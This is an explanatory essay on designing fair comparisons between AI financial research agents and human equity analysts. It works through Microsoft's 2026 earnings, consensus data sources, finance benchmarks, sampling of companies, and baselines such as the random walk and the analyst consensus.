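# Building valid comparisons between AI research agents and professional human analysts

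## What equity analysts produce and what a claim to match them must state

An equity analyst studies publicly traded companies, forecasts their profits and judges whether their shares are worth buying. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells one of the main databases of these forecasts. It collects them from more than 18,000 analysts at over 950 firms, according to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*, and its US records begin in 1976. Economists can therefore compare fifty years of dated forecasts with the profits companies later reported.

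AI research agents, which are much newer, are systems built on large language models that search, read, calculate and write over many steps to produce a forecast or a full report. Some of their makers, and some researchers, now say that these agents match or beat professional analysts, and in some cases they may well be right. But analysts produce several different things, at different times and for different readers, so the claim is unclear unless it states which of those things the AI was compared with.

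### Who analysts work for

*Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, groups analysts by employer. Sell-side analysts typically work for broker-dealers, which trade shares for customers, and make recommendations on the companies they cover. Many broker-dealers are also investment banks that earn fees from those companies, which puts pressure on what the analysts write. Buy-side analysts work for mutual funds, hedge funds and other money managers, and tell their employers what to buy, hold or sell. Independent analysts typically have no tie to the banks that bring a company's new shares to market, and often earn their income from subscriptions.

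For anyone testing an AI, buy-side and sell-side analysts differ mostly in the records they leave. Funds keep their analysts' advice private, so outsiders rarely have anything to score. Sell-side analysts publish named, dated numbers, which databases store. When a headline compares an AI with "human analysts", the humans are nearly always sell-side analysts, even if the reader pictures a stock-picker at a hedge fund.

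### One quarter at Microsoft

Sell-side work follows the calendar of company results. Microsoft's summer and autumn of 2026 make a convenient example, partly because the accounting was awkward.

On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion for the three months to 30 June. Its earnings per share (EPS), or profit divided by number of shares, were $4.81 under GAAP, the official US accounting rules, and $4.74 on a "non-GAAP" basis, which left out the effect of its investments in OpenAI. As Butters explained in *Largest Median Difference Between Non-GAAP EPS and GAAP EPS for DJIA Companies* (2024), a note for the data company FactSet, every listed US company reports GAAP earnings, and many add a second figure that supporters consider a better picture of day-to-day business. Most analysts forecast something close to that second figure, usually called street earnings, which is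 profit with one-off items removed.

Which items count as one-off is a matter of judgement, though, and Microsoft adjusted only for OpenAI. The $4.74 still included a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, as Quartz (2026) reported. Analysts had expected $4.24, so the headline beat was 50 cents. But Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)* (2026), an investment firm's note, warned that the two numbers were not on the same basis, because unusual items had added 27 cents relative to the guidance Microsoft gave in April. Without those items, the beat shrinks to 23 cents. A tester who scores July's forecasts against $4.74 therefore counts as forecast error 27 cents that the company's guidance had left out.

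The conference call followed that same afternoon, with chief executive Satya Nadella and chief financial officer Amy Hood taking part (Microsoft, 2026). On these calls, managers explain the quarter, take questions from analysts and usually give guidance, the company's own outlook for the months ahead. Analysts then change the assumptions in their spreadsheets and publish new numbers, often overnight.

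By the next day, Benzinga's *Microsoft Becomes Top Analyst Pick as Q4 Results ‘Change the Narrative’* (2026) listed several of them. Thomas Blakey of Cantor Fitzgerald had raised his target price, the share price an analyst expects (usually twelve months ahead), from $502 to $522. Gil Luria of DA Davidson and Samik Chatterjee of JPMorgan both had targets of $550. Each analyst also gave a recommendation, which is a buy, hold or sell rating. Luria's was "Buy" and the other two were "Overweight". The SEC guide warns that such terms mean different things at different firms, so a tester has to convert them to one scale before scoring.

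Data companies collect the new forecasts and combine them into a consensus, the mean or median of the current forecasts by the analysts who cover the company. A week after the results, S&P Global (2026) reported from its Visible Alpha database that analysts expected revenue of $90.7 billion for the July-to-September quarter, 0.7% more than before the results, and EPS of $19.66 for the full financial year.

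No single official consensus forecast exists. LSEG runs I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, which academic researchers have long used and which covers more than 22,000 companies. FactSet has a rival database with over 16,000 active companies, according to its *At a Glance*, and Bloomberg compiles a consensus for its terminal subscribers. Each provider has its own rules for which forecasts to include. Stockopedia's *About our estimates data*, which uses LSEG's older name, Refinitiv, says that once analysts start revising after a big event, LSEG drops the forecasts that nobody has updated. It also drops forecasts on a different accounting basis from the majority.

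Even the "actual" result used to judge forecasts can vary. FactSet stores one actual from the company's press release and another from the median of the brokers' figures, which it may revise for up to 100 days after the report. In the I/B/E/S definitions from LSEG (2025), every forecast has two dates, the day the analyst announced it and the day LSEG recorded it. A tester who wants to know what was public on a given morning must choose which date to use.

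As the next results approached in late October, the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), in *微软，业绩全面超预期*, reported LSEG's consensus as $4.73 a share, while Regnat (2026), in *Microsoft übertrifft die Erwartungen*, gave $4.72. A cent makes little difference to an investor, but it could decide a close contest between an AI and "the consensus", so a comparison should name the supplier of the consensus figure and the hour it was taken.

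Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, published on 28 October, reported EPS of $4.89 on the street (adjusted) basis and $4.92 under GAAP, so LSEG's consensus had been 16 cents, or about 3%, too low. The gap between the two bases can be much larger. For the equivalent quarter of 2025, the same release gives EPS of $4.13 on the adjusted basis and $3.72 under GAAP. A forecast of $4.10 for that quarter would have been 3 cents too low on the adjusted basis but 38 cents too high under GAAP.

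### The same quarter with an AI research agent

Suppose a user had given the job to an AI agent on 6 August, a week after the July results. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorganChase test of AI-written equity research, describes how such systems work. They break a task into parts, choose sources, run smaller analyses such as an EPS forecast, and merge everything into a structured report. For Microsoft, that would go roughly as follows.

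1. **Instruction.** The user asks for street EPS for the quarter to September, a target price, a recommendation and a report. Detail helps here. In preliminary trials Haque and colleagues got more comprehensive reports when they gave the agent a rubric drawn from professional reports than when they simply named the task, company and period.
2. **Plan.** The agent splits the job into questions: how fast is the cloud business growing, what will data centres cost, how many shares are there, what did management promise?
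3. **Search and reading.** It looks for the press release, the call transcript, regulatory filings and news. What it finds may send it back to change the plan.
4. **Calculation.** Often it writes and runs a short program. A very crude one would take the July figure of $4.74, assume that profit margins and the share count stay put, and scale it by expected revenue: 4.74 × 90.7 ÷ 90.0, or about $4.78.
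5. **Writing.** It drafts the usual parts of an analyst's report, namely a company and industry overview, a recommendation with the reasons for it, financial projections and a discussion of risks, and attaches citations.

The crude sum in step 4 contains a mistake that a supervisor would catch, because July's $4.74 included the 27 cents of unusual items. Without them, the same method gives about $4.50. The actual figure was $4.89, so the uncorrected sum missed by 11 cents, the corrected one by 39 and LSEG's consensus by 16. Anyone who had run the uncorrected version could truthfully have announced that their AI beat Wall Street on Microsoft's earnings.

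### Six things a complete claim has to name

A claim that an AI "matches a human analyst" is incomplete unless it states the AI system and version, the task, the companies and period, the humans, the information each side had, the score and the margin. A claimant who omits any of these can choose it after seeing the results.

The Microsoft calculation covers one company in one quarter, which is too little to support a general claim, so a claim to match analysts must state the companies and period it covers. It must also specify the task. Haque and colleagues compared four agents from 2025, running on models that have since been surpassed, with professional reports on 25 large US companies. They scored the forecasts by SMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which in its usual form divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. (For October's consensus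 on Microsoft, that gives 0.16 ÷ 4.81, or 3.3%.) All four agents beat the analysts of one firm, called Firm A, on free cash flow, the cash a business has left after its investments, with errors of 10% to 19% against 52%, but lost on revenue, with errors of 19% to 25% against 11%. "Forecasting company finances" covers both results, so the claimant has to say which quantity was forecast, how far ahead and on which accounting basis.

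The human side of a comparison might be one analyst, one firm or the consensus of forty people, and an average is usually more accurate than its individual members because some of their mistakes cancel out. Firm A was one of two institutions whose reports the researchers could get through a paid Yahoo Finance subscription. This was sensible because other researchers can buy the same reports, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done against the large investment banks, whose research mostly goes to clients.

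Information and score are easier to get wrong, as a much larger study illustrates. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 45,964 quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024 to test 13 language models on forecasting the next quarter's GAAP earnings per share. They took analysts' forecasts and actual results from I/B/E/S. The study specifies most of what a complete claim needs, but the models had more information than the analysts, whose forecasts were all made before each filing came out. In the fullest version of the test, a model saw management's discussion in the new filing, the company's ranking against others on its financial figures, and the analysts' average forecast. Even so, the models did not consistently beat individual analysts.

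In the same study, the models' forecasts averaged the 43.4th percentile of the analyst distribution. Wang and colleagues computed this percentile by counting how many analysts had forecast a figure no higher than the model's. It therefore means only that the models' forecasts were, on average, slightly lower than the median analyst's, not that the models were more accurate than 43% of analysts. A model could sit at the 50th percentile every time and still be badly wrong whenever the analysts were. Accuracy against the reported figure is a separate score, and it can worsen even as forecasts move closer to the analysts'. When the researchers had the models adjust the consensus rather than forecast from scratch, more forecasts landed inside the analysts' range, but the average error grew.

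To be testable, a claim to match analysts must also state a margin, which Wang and colleagues do not set. The margin is the most by which the AI can do worse than the baseline (the forecaster or rule against which it is scored) and still count as matching it. It must be fixed in advance, because otherwise a claimant can call any gap small.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their agents fell short of the professionals overall, but they also write that the agents "match analyst-level accuracy on selected metrics", a claim that could easily be quoted without its context. For EPS, it rests on two agents with errors of 27.2%, against 27.6% for Firm A. The other two agents had errors of 33.6% and 39.1%. Across six financial measures and four agents, the agents beat Firm A in 6 of 24 comparisons, four of them on free cash flow. If the metrics can be selected after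 the results are known, it is hard to see what result would have made the claim false.

Here is a version for EPS that could fail. The sample size and the margin are illustrative.

> On 4 January 2027 we will pick 200 companies at random from the S&P 500 members that Firm A covers. The version of Agent X on sale that day will forecast street EPS for the four quarters each company reports in 2027. It will make each forecast on the day Firm A's analyst publishes the last report before the results, using only public documents older than that report and no analyst's estimates. Over all 800 forecasts, the agent's SMAPE against the company's own adjusted EPS will be at most one percentage point higher than Firm A's.

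If Firm A's average error is 6% and the agent's is 7.5%, the claim is false, and citing free cash flow or dropping a bad quarter cannot change that. If the agent's error is 6.8%, the claim holds, subject to a non-inferiority test, which statisticians use to check whether luck could explain a gap that size.

Some of these choices are debatable. Barring the agent from analysts' estimates puts it at a disadvantage, because Firm A's analyst can read what rivals expect, but an agent that could look up the consensus might pass the test by repeating it. One percentage point may also be too generous, since it comes to about five cents a share on Microsoft's October earnings. A critic can raise either objection before January and ask for different terms. A claim that refers only to "selected metrics" doesn't allow this.

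## Choosing the tasks and the companies

Analysts rank forecasting near the bottom of the activities that earn them money, so a test that uses earnings forecasts because they are easy to score may measure only a small part of the job. Choosing companies for convenience may also determine the result before any forecasts are made.

### What clients pay analysts for

Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed US sell-side analysts for a working paper that became *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). The survey listed nine factors that might affect an analyst's pay. Analysts rated industry knowledge highest, and also gave high ratings to standing in rankings and broker votes, professional integrity and responsiveness to clients. They gave the lowest ratings to the accuracy and timeliness of earnings forecasts and the profitability of recommendations.

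Broker votes explain much of this. Fund managers use them to direct trading commissions to the brokers whose service they value, and 82.7% of the analysts called the votes very important for their careers. Only 37.3% said the same of the well-known ranking by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. One interviewee's firm allocated a quarter of its bonus pool by broker votes.

Analysts' service to clients includes access to company managers. More than half of the analysts reported direct contact with management at least five times a year, and one said clients pay close attention when he mentions a recent half-hour with senior executives. Private communication with management also ranked second among the inputs to analysts' earnings forecasts, again behind industry knowledge. An AI agent that reads only public documents has to forecast without that communication.

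Investors give a similar account. A CFA Institute blog post reports that fund managers in one long-running poll ranked industry expertise first every year for a decade, while their other preferences changed. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More*, a study of analysts who win the "All-American" title in such polls, notes that forecast accuracy and stock picking typically rank near the bottom of about a dozen criteria. For the October 2025 edition of the poll, the polling firm Extel collected answers from 4,430 people at 1,705 investment firms and gave more weight to firms that pay more in commissions (BofA Global Research, 2026). *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (IR Impact, 2014) reported that fewer than 3% of buy-side analysts called buy, hold and sell ratings very useful.

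Accuracy still matters. The analysts said their main reason for forecasting accurately was that the forecasts feed their recommendations, and they rated profitable recommendations as relevant to their pay, though less so than other things. (Pay incentives can also bias what analysts publish, which is a separate problem for the tester.) An agent that forecast earnings better than every analyst would be valuable to a fund. That result would support the claim that the agent forecasts earnings better than analysts, but it would be little evidence of whether the fund could do without them.

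### What each kind of test can show

Testers can score at least five parts of the work.

| Task | Yardstick | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about company filings | An answer key written by experts | The agent finds the right figures in public documents and calculates with them correctly |
| Forecasts of EPS, revenue and so on | The figure the company later reports | The agent predicts results as well as the named forecasters, for those companies and that period |
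| Valuation, including target prices | The later share price, or an expert's model built from the same inputs | Against the share price, very little unless the sample is huge, since market swings swamp skill. Against an expert's model, competent method |
| Recommendations | Later returns compared with the market or similar shares | Stock picking that could make money, if it survives trading costs and covers enough shares and years |
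| Full research reports | Scores from expert readers or a rubric | Readers find the analysis useful and well argued, whether or not its forecasts come true |

Exams are a sixth possibility and the weakest. Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, accepts that language models now pass mock papers at all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. He passed all three levels himself, but writes that doing so did not make him a good analyst and that his judgment came later, from the market and painful mistakes.

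Answering questions about company filings comes close to what buy-side analysts do, though it looks like the most basic task in the table. Brown, Call and colleagues (2016) surveyed 344 buy-side analysts at 181 investment firms for *The activities of buy-side analysts and the determinants of their stock recommendations*. The analysts found annual and quarterly filings more useful for deciding what to recommend than conference calls or management's earnings guidance. An agent that reads filings reliably would therefore help with work that professionals value. None of these tests covers calls to clients or meetings with executives, because those leave no public record to score.

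### Question benchmarks and the missing human score

The best-known filing test is Vals AI's *Finance Agent*. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Models hold all of the top 38 places, and readers cannot tell from the leaderboard whether a professional would score above or below 69.47%.

Vals AI describes the design most fully for version 2, which the current version replaced. It had 927 questions in nine categories. One required comparing the software company Rapid7's results for a quarter with its earlier guidance. Experts broke each answer into weighted checks and marked some as dealbreakers, facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must contain. A response that failed a dealbreaker scored zero, and otherwise it earned partial credit. Three language models did the grading. The best score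 was 84.8% on earnings analysis but only 34.5% on financial modelling.

The questions target the depth expected of a "2nd or 3rd-year investment banking analyst". That is a junior employee who builds models for deals, whereas a sell-side equity analyst may have covered one industry for twenty years. Someone who reads that AI "performs at analyst level" could therefore mistake a comparison with the junior banker for one with the experienced equity analyst.

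A percentage score also means something different on each version of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 in June with 64.37%, as Vals AI reported, but scored 51.51% on version 2. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash by almost three points on version 2 and led it by two on version 2.1. If a group of analysts had taken each version, their scores would have shown how much harder or easier the test had become.

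*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) includes a row for human experts in its results, with an average time of 16.8 minutes and an average cost of $25.66 per question, but the accuracy column is blank. The experts had written the answer key, so scoring them against it would have meant little. A meaningful accuracy score would have required other experts who had not seen the key. At those rates, one analyst could have answered all 537 questions in about 150 hours for under $14,000, though someone new to a question would probably need longer than the person who wrote it.

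In *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to judgement. They recorded pairs of hedge fund analysts discussing a company by phone, and used a language model to turn each conversation into a rubric of three or four themes, each with a handful of "moves" that a good answer should make. One theme for the satellite company Iridium is why its radio frequencies keep working in storms and under trees. The agent receives filings, news and call transcripts and must write an argued view.

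An answer covers a theme with four or five moves if it makes at least three of them and backs each with a document it cites. To get a perfect score, an answer must cover every theme and include a passage that reconciles conflicting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, got a perfect score in about 15% of attempts.

The agents fell short of a perfect score on most tasks, but a third hedge fund analyst might well have done so too, because two good analysts can read the same filings and care about different things. The rubric measures agreement with one particular pair of analysts, and Cho and colleagues concede that another pair might have produced a different rubric. In several cases an agent went further than the rubric required, in ways that human reviewers thought worth considering, and earned no extra credit. No human took the test. Newer models have also since overtaken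 the ones tested.

Task selection also makes comparison difficult. Cho and colleagues chose their 102 tasks from a pool of 5,112, partly for difficulty. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues' *BigFinanceBench* (2026) comes from Rogo, a company that sells a financial research agent. Fifty-two experts, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote its 928 questions and a point-by-point rubric for each. A question qualified only if Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system had failed it, so the selection worked directly against AI.

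Such a filter can make the weaker performer look stronger. Suppose an agent answers 900 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and an analyst answers 850. A tester then keeps only the 100 questions the agent got wrong. The agent now scores 0%, while the analyst, who got 60 of them right, scores 60%.

In practice the tilt is milder, because the rubric gives partial credit and newer models have replaced the ones the authors set out to defeat. The best score in the paper was 58.8% of rubric points. By 3 August 2026 the leader on the live table had 67.1%, with 53.4% of final answers correct, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide from another vendor. It is hard to know how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the filter without a human score on the same questions, and the paper's main results include ten agents but no people.

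Difficult questions are a sensible choice for finding where agents fail, and Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues say clearly that their set is not a "frequency-weighted census of analyst workloads". Rogo's announcement more loosely describes the questions as "the work finance professionals actually do".

To measure how well an agent handles analysts' work as a whole, a tester has to sample tasks that reflect the mix of requests analysts receive. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) partly does this, with 230 tasks drawn from real requests. Average quality scores fell from 89.44 on direct retrieval to 79.18 on the most complex tasks, so a set weighted towards simple look-ups would overstate how well agents do the work.

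Benchmarks can include people. *FinHopper* (2026) compared models with human experts on chains of linked financial questions, mostly in Chinese and about the Chinese market. The best model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, trailed the experts by a wide margin, especially on chains of more than four steps. That result supports a comparison between humans and one model, which is now dated. A score of 69.47% without a human baseline can only be used to rank models.

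### How the mix of companies can decide the winner

Even when everyone answers the same questions, the way those questions are weighted can change who ranks first. Bigeard and colleagues reported accuracy in two ways. When each of the nine categories counted equally, OpenAI's o3 led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 46.8% to 45.9%. When each question counted equally, Claude led by 52.0% to 51.4%. Both gaps were well inside the margin of error, but either company could truthfully have claimed that its model scored higher.

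The choice of companies also matters, because there is evidence that AI and human strengths differ by company type. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators to predict share returns. It beat most human analysts overall and did best where information was transparent but voluminous. Humans did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, for example at companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. A plausible reason is that the fate of a distressed company depends on what its lenders will agree to, and little of that appears in a filing.

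Cao and colleagues' system predates today's agents, which can search the news and read court documents, so the boundary has probably moved. I would be surprised if it had vanished, but a tester can check.

In an invented test, an agent and a group of analysts forecast EPS for the same 200 companies. Some of the companies are well documented, with steady businesses and long, clear filings. For these, the agent's average error is 5% and the analysts' is 6%. The others are hard to analyze because they are in distress or own mostly intangible assets. For these, the agent's average error is 14% and the analysts' is 10%. The rows below differ only in how many companies of each kind the tester picked.

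| Companies in the sample | Agent's average error | Analysts' average error | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 well documented, 20 hard to read | 5.9% | 6.4% | Agent |
| 160 well documented, 40 hard to read | 6.8% | 6.8% | Neither |
| 120 well documented, 80 hard to read | 8.6% | 7.6% | Analysts |

The agent leads by one point on companies that are easy to read and trails by four on those that are hard to read, so it wins overall whenever fewer than one company in five is hard to read. If it had led on both kinds, it would have won with any mix of the two.

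A tester can bias the choice of companies without meaning to. Brown and colleagues found that client demand matters most when analysts decide which companies to cover, and that trading volume, growth prospects and market value also rate highly. Any test that needs analysts' forecasts therefore leans towards large, popular shares, and choosing companies from a large-company index makes it lean further. A tester who takes today's index members and runs the forecasts on past years also leaves out the companies that collapsed in between, which are the cases where Cao and colleagues found humans strongest.

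A comparison can also mislead when the agent and the analysts forecast different companies. Suppose the agent's average error is 5% on companies that are easy to forecast and 9% on hard ones, while the analysts' errors are 6% and 10%. If half of the agent's companies are hard but only a tenth of the analysts' are, the agent's overall error is 7.0% and the analysts' is 6.4%. The agent looks worse because it has a larger share of hard companies, even though it is more accurate on both kinds.

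### A sampling rule

The following procedure removes most of the tester's freedom to pick a sample that favors one side. The tester should publish every step before either side makes any forecasts.

1. **List the population.** Write down every company the claim will cover, as of a stated date. "All US-listed companies with at least three current analyst forecasts on 4 January 2027" would do. For a test on past years, use the list as it stood then.
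2. **Sort the companies into types, using only earlier data.** Debt and interest costs can identify distress. Intangible assets are trickier, since US accounting rules keep most home-grown brands and research off the balance sheet, so research spending as a share of sales may work better. Critics can argue about the cut-offs at this stage.
3. **Draw at random within each type.** Rare types need extra companies, or their averages will be too noisy to read. Both sides then forecast every company drawn.
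4. **Weight the results back to the population.** If the list has 3,000 companies and 750 are hard to read, that group counts for a quarter of the overall score, however many of them the tester drew.
5. **Keep the casualties.** Companies that go bankrupt or get taken over during the test stay in, under a scoring rule written in advance.
6. **Cover at least four consecutive quarters.** Many retailers earn much of their profit around Christmas, and a single quarter can be freakish for everyone at once. A calm year also reveals little about a recession. Past years offer more variety, but a model may remember how they turned out, so a tester who sticks to the future should put the year in the claim.
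7. **Report each type separately**, next to the overall figure.

If a quarter of the 3,000 companies are hard to read, the errors from the invented test give the agent a weighted error of 7.25% and the analysts 7.0%. With a margin of one percentage point, and ignoring chance, the agent matches the analysts overall, but its error is four points higher on the 750 hard-to-read companies. An investor who mostly buys distressed shares needs to know about that gap more than the overall result, which is the reason for step 7. The tester could also require the agent to stay within the margin on each type of company, a stricter standard that this agent would fail.

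## Choosing the baseline: simple rules, single analysts and the consensus

After sampling the companies, the tester needs to choose a baseline to compare the agent against. The same AI forecasts may beat one baseline and lose to another.

LSEG's consensus missed Microsoft's street EPS of $4.89 for the quarter to September 2026 by 16 cents. Repeating the previous quarter's $4.74 would have missed by 15 cents, and repeating the $4.13 from the same quarter a year earlier would have missed by 76 cents. An agent that missed by 50 cents would lose badly to the first rule and easily beat the second, and someone reporting the result could describe either rule as "a simple no-change forecast".

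The usual baselines run roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Baseline | How the tester builds it | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Repeat the last comparable figure | The agent knows something beyond the old results |
| Statistical model | Fit a formula to past data | The agent adds something to a formula |
| Median single analyst | Take the middle error among each company's analysts | The agent is more accurate than a typical analyst |
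| Consensus | Average the current forecasts | The agent improves on a number investors can already look up |
| Analysts picked in advance | Rank analysts on past accuracy and fix the names | The agent beats the best forecasters anyone could have identified at the time |

A bias-corrected consensus, which removes the consensus's average past error, is often even harder to beat. The order is only a rough guide, because at long horizons the random walk can beat the analysts ranked above it.

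### Analysts against the random walk

Fried and Givoly (1982) compared analysts' earnings forecasts with simple rules for 424 US companies from 1969 to 1979, using forecasts made about eight months before the end of the financial year. The analysts' average error was 16.4% of reported EPS, compared with 20.3% for a random walk and 19.3% for a version that added each company's past growth. The analysts' error was therefore about a fifth lower than that of the random walk, a rule anyone could apply almost instantly.

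*A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) summarizes other early comparisons, in which analysts also usually beat statistical models by modest margins. Four quarters ahead, Collins and Hopwood (1980) found errors of 31.7% for analysts and 32.9% for the best statistical model. Hopwood and McKeown (1982) found 22.5% for analysts and 26.1% for a random walk. But the samples ranged from 50 companies to a few hundred, most of them large and long established, partly because the statistical models needed ten to twenty years of past earnings.

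Bradshaw and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more data, using consensus forecasts for 10,919 companies between 1983 and 2008, issued up to three years before the results. They left out companies that had made a loss in the year the random walk started from. They measured each error as a share of the company's stock price, then subtracted the analysts' error from the random walk's. The analysts' average lead, converted to dollars on a $100 share, was as follows.

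| Months before the results | Earnings the random walk repeats | Analysts' lead in the last month before the results | Analysts' lead in the earliest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | One year before the target year | $2.82 | $0.35 |
| 12 to 23 | Two years before | $1.34 | −$0.14 |
| 24 to 35 | Three years before | $0.66 | −$0.41 |

The analysts' lead of $2.82 is large, since many $100 shares earn only about $5 a year. But that lead is for forecasts made in the month of the results, when analysts had already seen three of the four quarters and the random walk was still using a year-old figure. The lead was only 35 cents for forecasts made eleven months out, and the analysts were 41 cents less accurate than the random walk almost three years out.

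The analysts' lead over the random walk jumps from $0.35 at 11 months to $1.34 at 12 because the target switches to the following year, so the random walk has to repeat earnings from two years before the target. Much of the lead therefore came from the age of the random walk's earnings figure. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated the random walk every quarter, using the latest four quarters' earnings, the analysts' lead never exceeded 62 cents on a $100 share. A tester who wants a fair random walk should therefore give it the newest published results. Even then, analysts keep some timing advantage because they can use news that arrives between results.

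At three years, the random walk beat forecasts that the researchers had constructed. Few analysts publish forecasts that far ahead, so the researchers took each two-year forecast and grew it at the analysts' long-term growth rate. Where analysts had published an explicit three-year forecast, the 2010 draft reports that they beat the random walk by 54 cents at 24 months and 20 cents at 35 months. Those companies may well have been easier to forecast, but it is too strong to say that analysts lose to a random walk at three years.

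The random walk's advantage over analysts also varied with company size and age. Among small companies, it was more accurate by almost $1.50 on a $100 share at 23 months. At 35 months, its advantage was $1.16 among companies in their first year in the I/B/E/S database, against 12 cents among those with at least five years there. An AI tested on long-range forecasts for small, young companies could therefore beat the analysts comfortably and still be less accurate than a rule that uses only past earnings.

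The published version of the paper, *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (2012), adds a third forecast, which extrapolates the analysts' one-year forecast to later years and was the most accurate of the three at two and three years. The draft finds that analysts do best when they forecast falling profits, but the published abstract lists falling profits among the cases where the random walk is more accurate, so neither finding is a sound basis for designing a test. *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings* (2011) found analysts no more accurate than a random walk for the fourth and fifth years.

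Researchers testing forecasts two or more years ahead should therefore score the random walk (no change) and the extrapolated forecast alongside the analysts. An agent that matches analysts at four years may have matched people who did no better than a no-change forecast.

Most AI tests, though, use forecasts one quarter ahead, where the random walk is a weak baseline. Because many companies' earnings are seasonal, the usual quarterly version repeats the figure from the same quarter of the previous year. For a fast-growing company such as Microsoft, that forecast will nearly always be too low. An agent should at least beat this baseline before it is compared with humans.

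### Statistical models

Elaborate formulas have rarely forecast annual earnings much better than a random walk. They do better on quarterly earnings, and machine learning has improved them further, so a serious quarterly test should include one.

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, a study of a different question, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict EPS from 66 inputs. Its root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, was 1.85, against 2.14 for the analysts. Because the method is decades old and runs on a laptop, an AI agent that costs several dollars a forecast ought to beat it.

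However, the comparison favors the random forest. The researchers trained it on a random 70% of company-years and tested it on the rest, so results from 2024 could help it predict 2022, as they acknowledge. A tester should fit the model only on data that was public before each forecast. The 66 inputs also include the consensus and dozens of signals taken from the analysts' own reports, so the forest depends on the analysts' work to improve on their forecasts.

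Two models are therefore worth running. One should use only company accounts and share prices, and an agent that loses to it has added nothing to what a formula can extract from them. The other should also use analysts' forecasts, which makes it a rival to the consensus.

### The median analyst and the consensus

"The median analyst" can mean the error of the median forecast, which is a form of consensus, or the median of the individual errors, which describes a typical analyst. The second is usually easier to beat.

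Suppose five analysts forecast EPS of $0.92, $0.96, $1.03, $1.06 and $1.08, and the company reports $0.97. Their errors are 5, 1, 6, 9 and 11 cents, so the typical analyst missed by 6 cents. The consensus, which is the mean of the five forecasts, is $1.01 and missed by 4 cents. An agent that forecast $1.02 missed by 5 cents, so it was more accurate than the typical analyst but less accurate than the consensus.

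The example reflects a general rule. Let *f* be each analyst's forecast and *a* the actual result. The error of the mean forecast is the absolute value of the average of the (*f* − *a*) terms, so misses above and below the result cancel. The average individual error is the average of the terms' absolute values, so nothing cancels. The error of the mean forecast can therefore never be larger than the average individual error, for any company or quarter. The two are equal only when no errors offset each other, such as when every analyst is too low, and this is more likely when analysts copy one another. The rule applies to averages, so comparisons that use medians can occasionally go the other way, but over many companies the consensus is normally harder to beat than a single analyst.

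Wang and colleagues had 13 models forecast next-quarter EPS from company filings and used the easier median benchmark, the median of the individual analysts' errors. For each filing, they checked whether the model's error was smaller than this median and whether it was smaller than the smallest analyst error. The strongest models that forecast directly, without being told to adjust the consensus, beat the median analyst on roughly 40% to 43% of events and the best analyst on roughly 22% to 25%.

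A model as good as the typical analyst would beat the median about half the time, so these models fell short despite having newer information than the analysts. When the models adjusted the consensus instead, one of the 13, Llama-Fin-8B, got past half, at 52.5%.

These results are weak evidence of how well the best AI of late 2026 would do. All 13 models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, were open, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough guide to its size). Each answered from the material it was given, without searching, using a spreadsheet or making a second attempt. A current agent from a leading laboratory does all three and runs on a much stronger model. The study fairly shows what a small, cheap model can do with a filing, but a frontier agent would probably do better on the same events.

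A tester who uses the consensus as the baseline also has to check how recent its forecasts are. Ramnath, Rock and Shane (2008), in *The financial analyst forecasting literature*, repeat a warning from an earlier review that ready-made I/B/E/S consensus figures may include forecasts that analysts haven't updated since the last big announcement. The tester can avoid this problem by discarding old individual forecasts and averaging the rest. A 90-day limit is common, though a profit warning makes even a week-old forecast out of date. Stale forecasts make the consensus easier to beat, so they exaggerate the AI's performance.

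### The best analyst, before and after the event

How impressive it is for an AI to beat the best analyst on one company in four depends on how many analysts there were and how close their forecasts were to each other.

Suppose ten equally skilled analysts each miss by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 11 cents, independently of the others. The average miss is 5.5 cents, but the smallest of the ten misses averages only 1 cent. With 21 analysts, it would average half a cent. Whoever happens to come closest looks several times as accurate as the rest, but next quarter it will probably be someone else. No investor could have followed "the best analyst" in this sense, because that analyst can be identified only after the results are out.

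The best forecast from a group of ten analysts is an unfair baseline for an AI agent, because the agent has to commit to one forecast while the group gets ten attempts. An agent exactly as skilled as the ten would beat them all only one time in eleven, or 9%. Against five analysts it would do so one time in six, and against three, one time in four.

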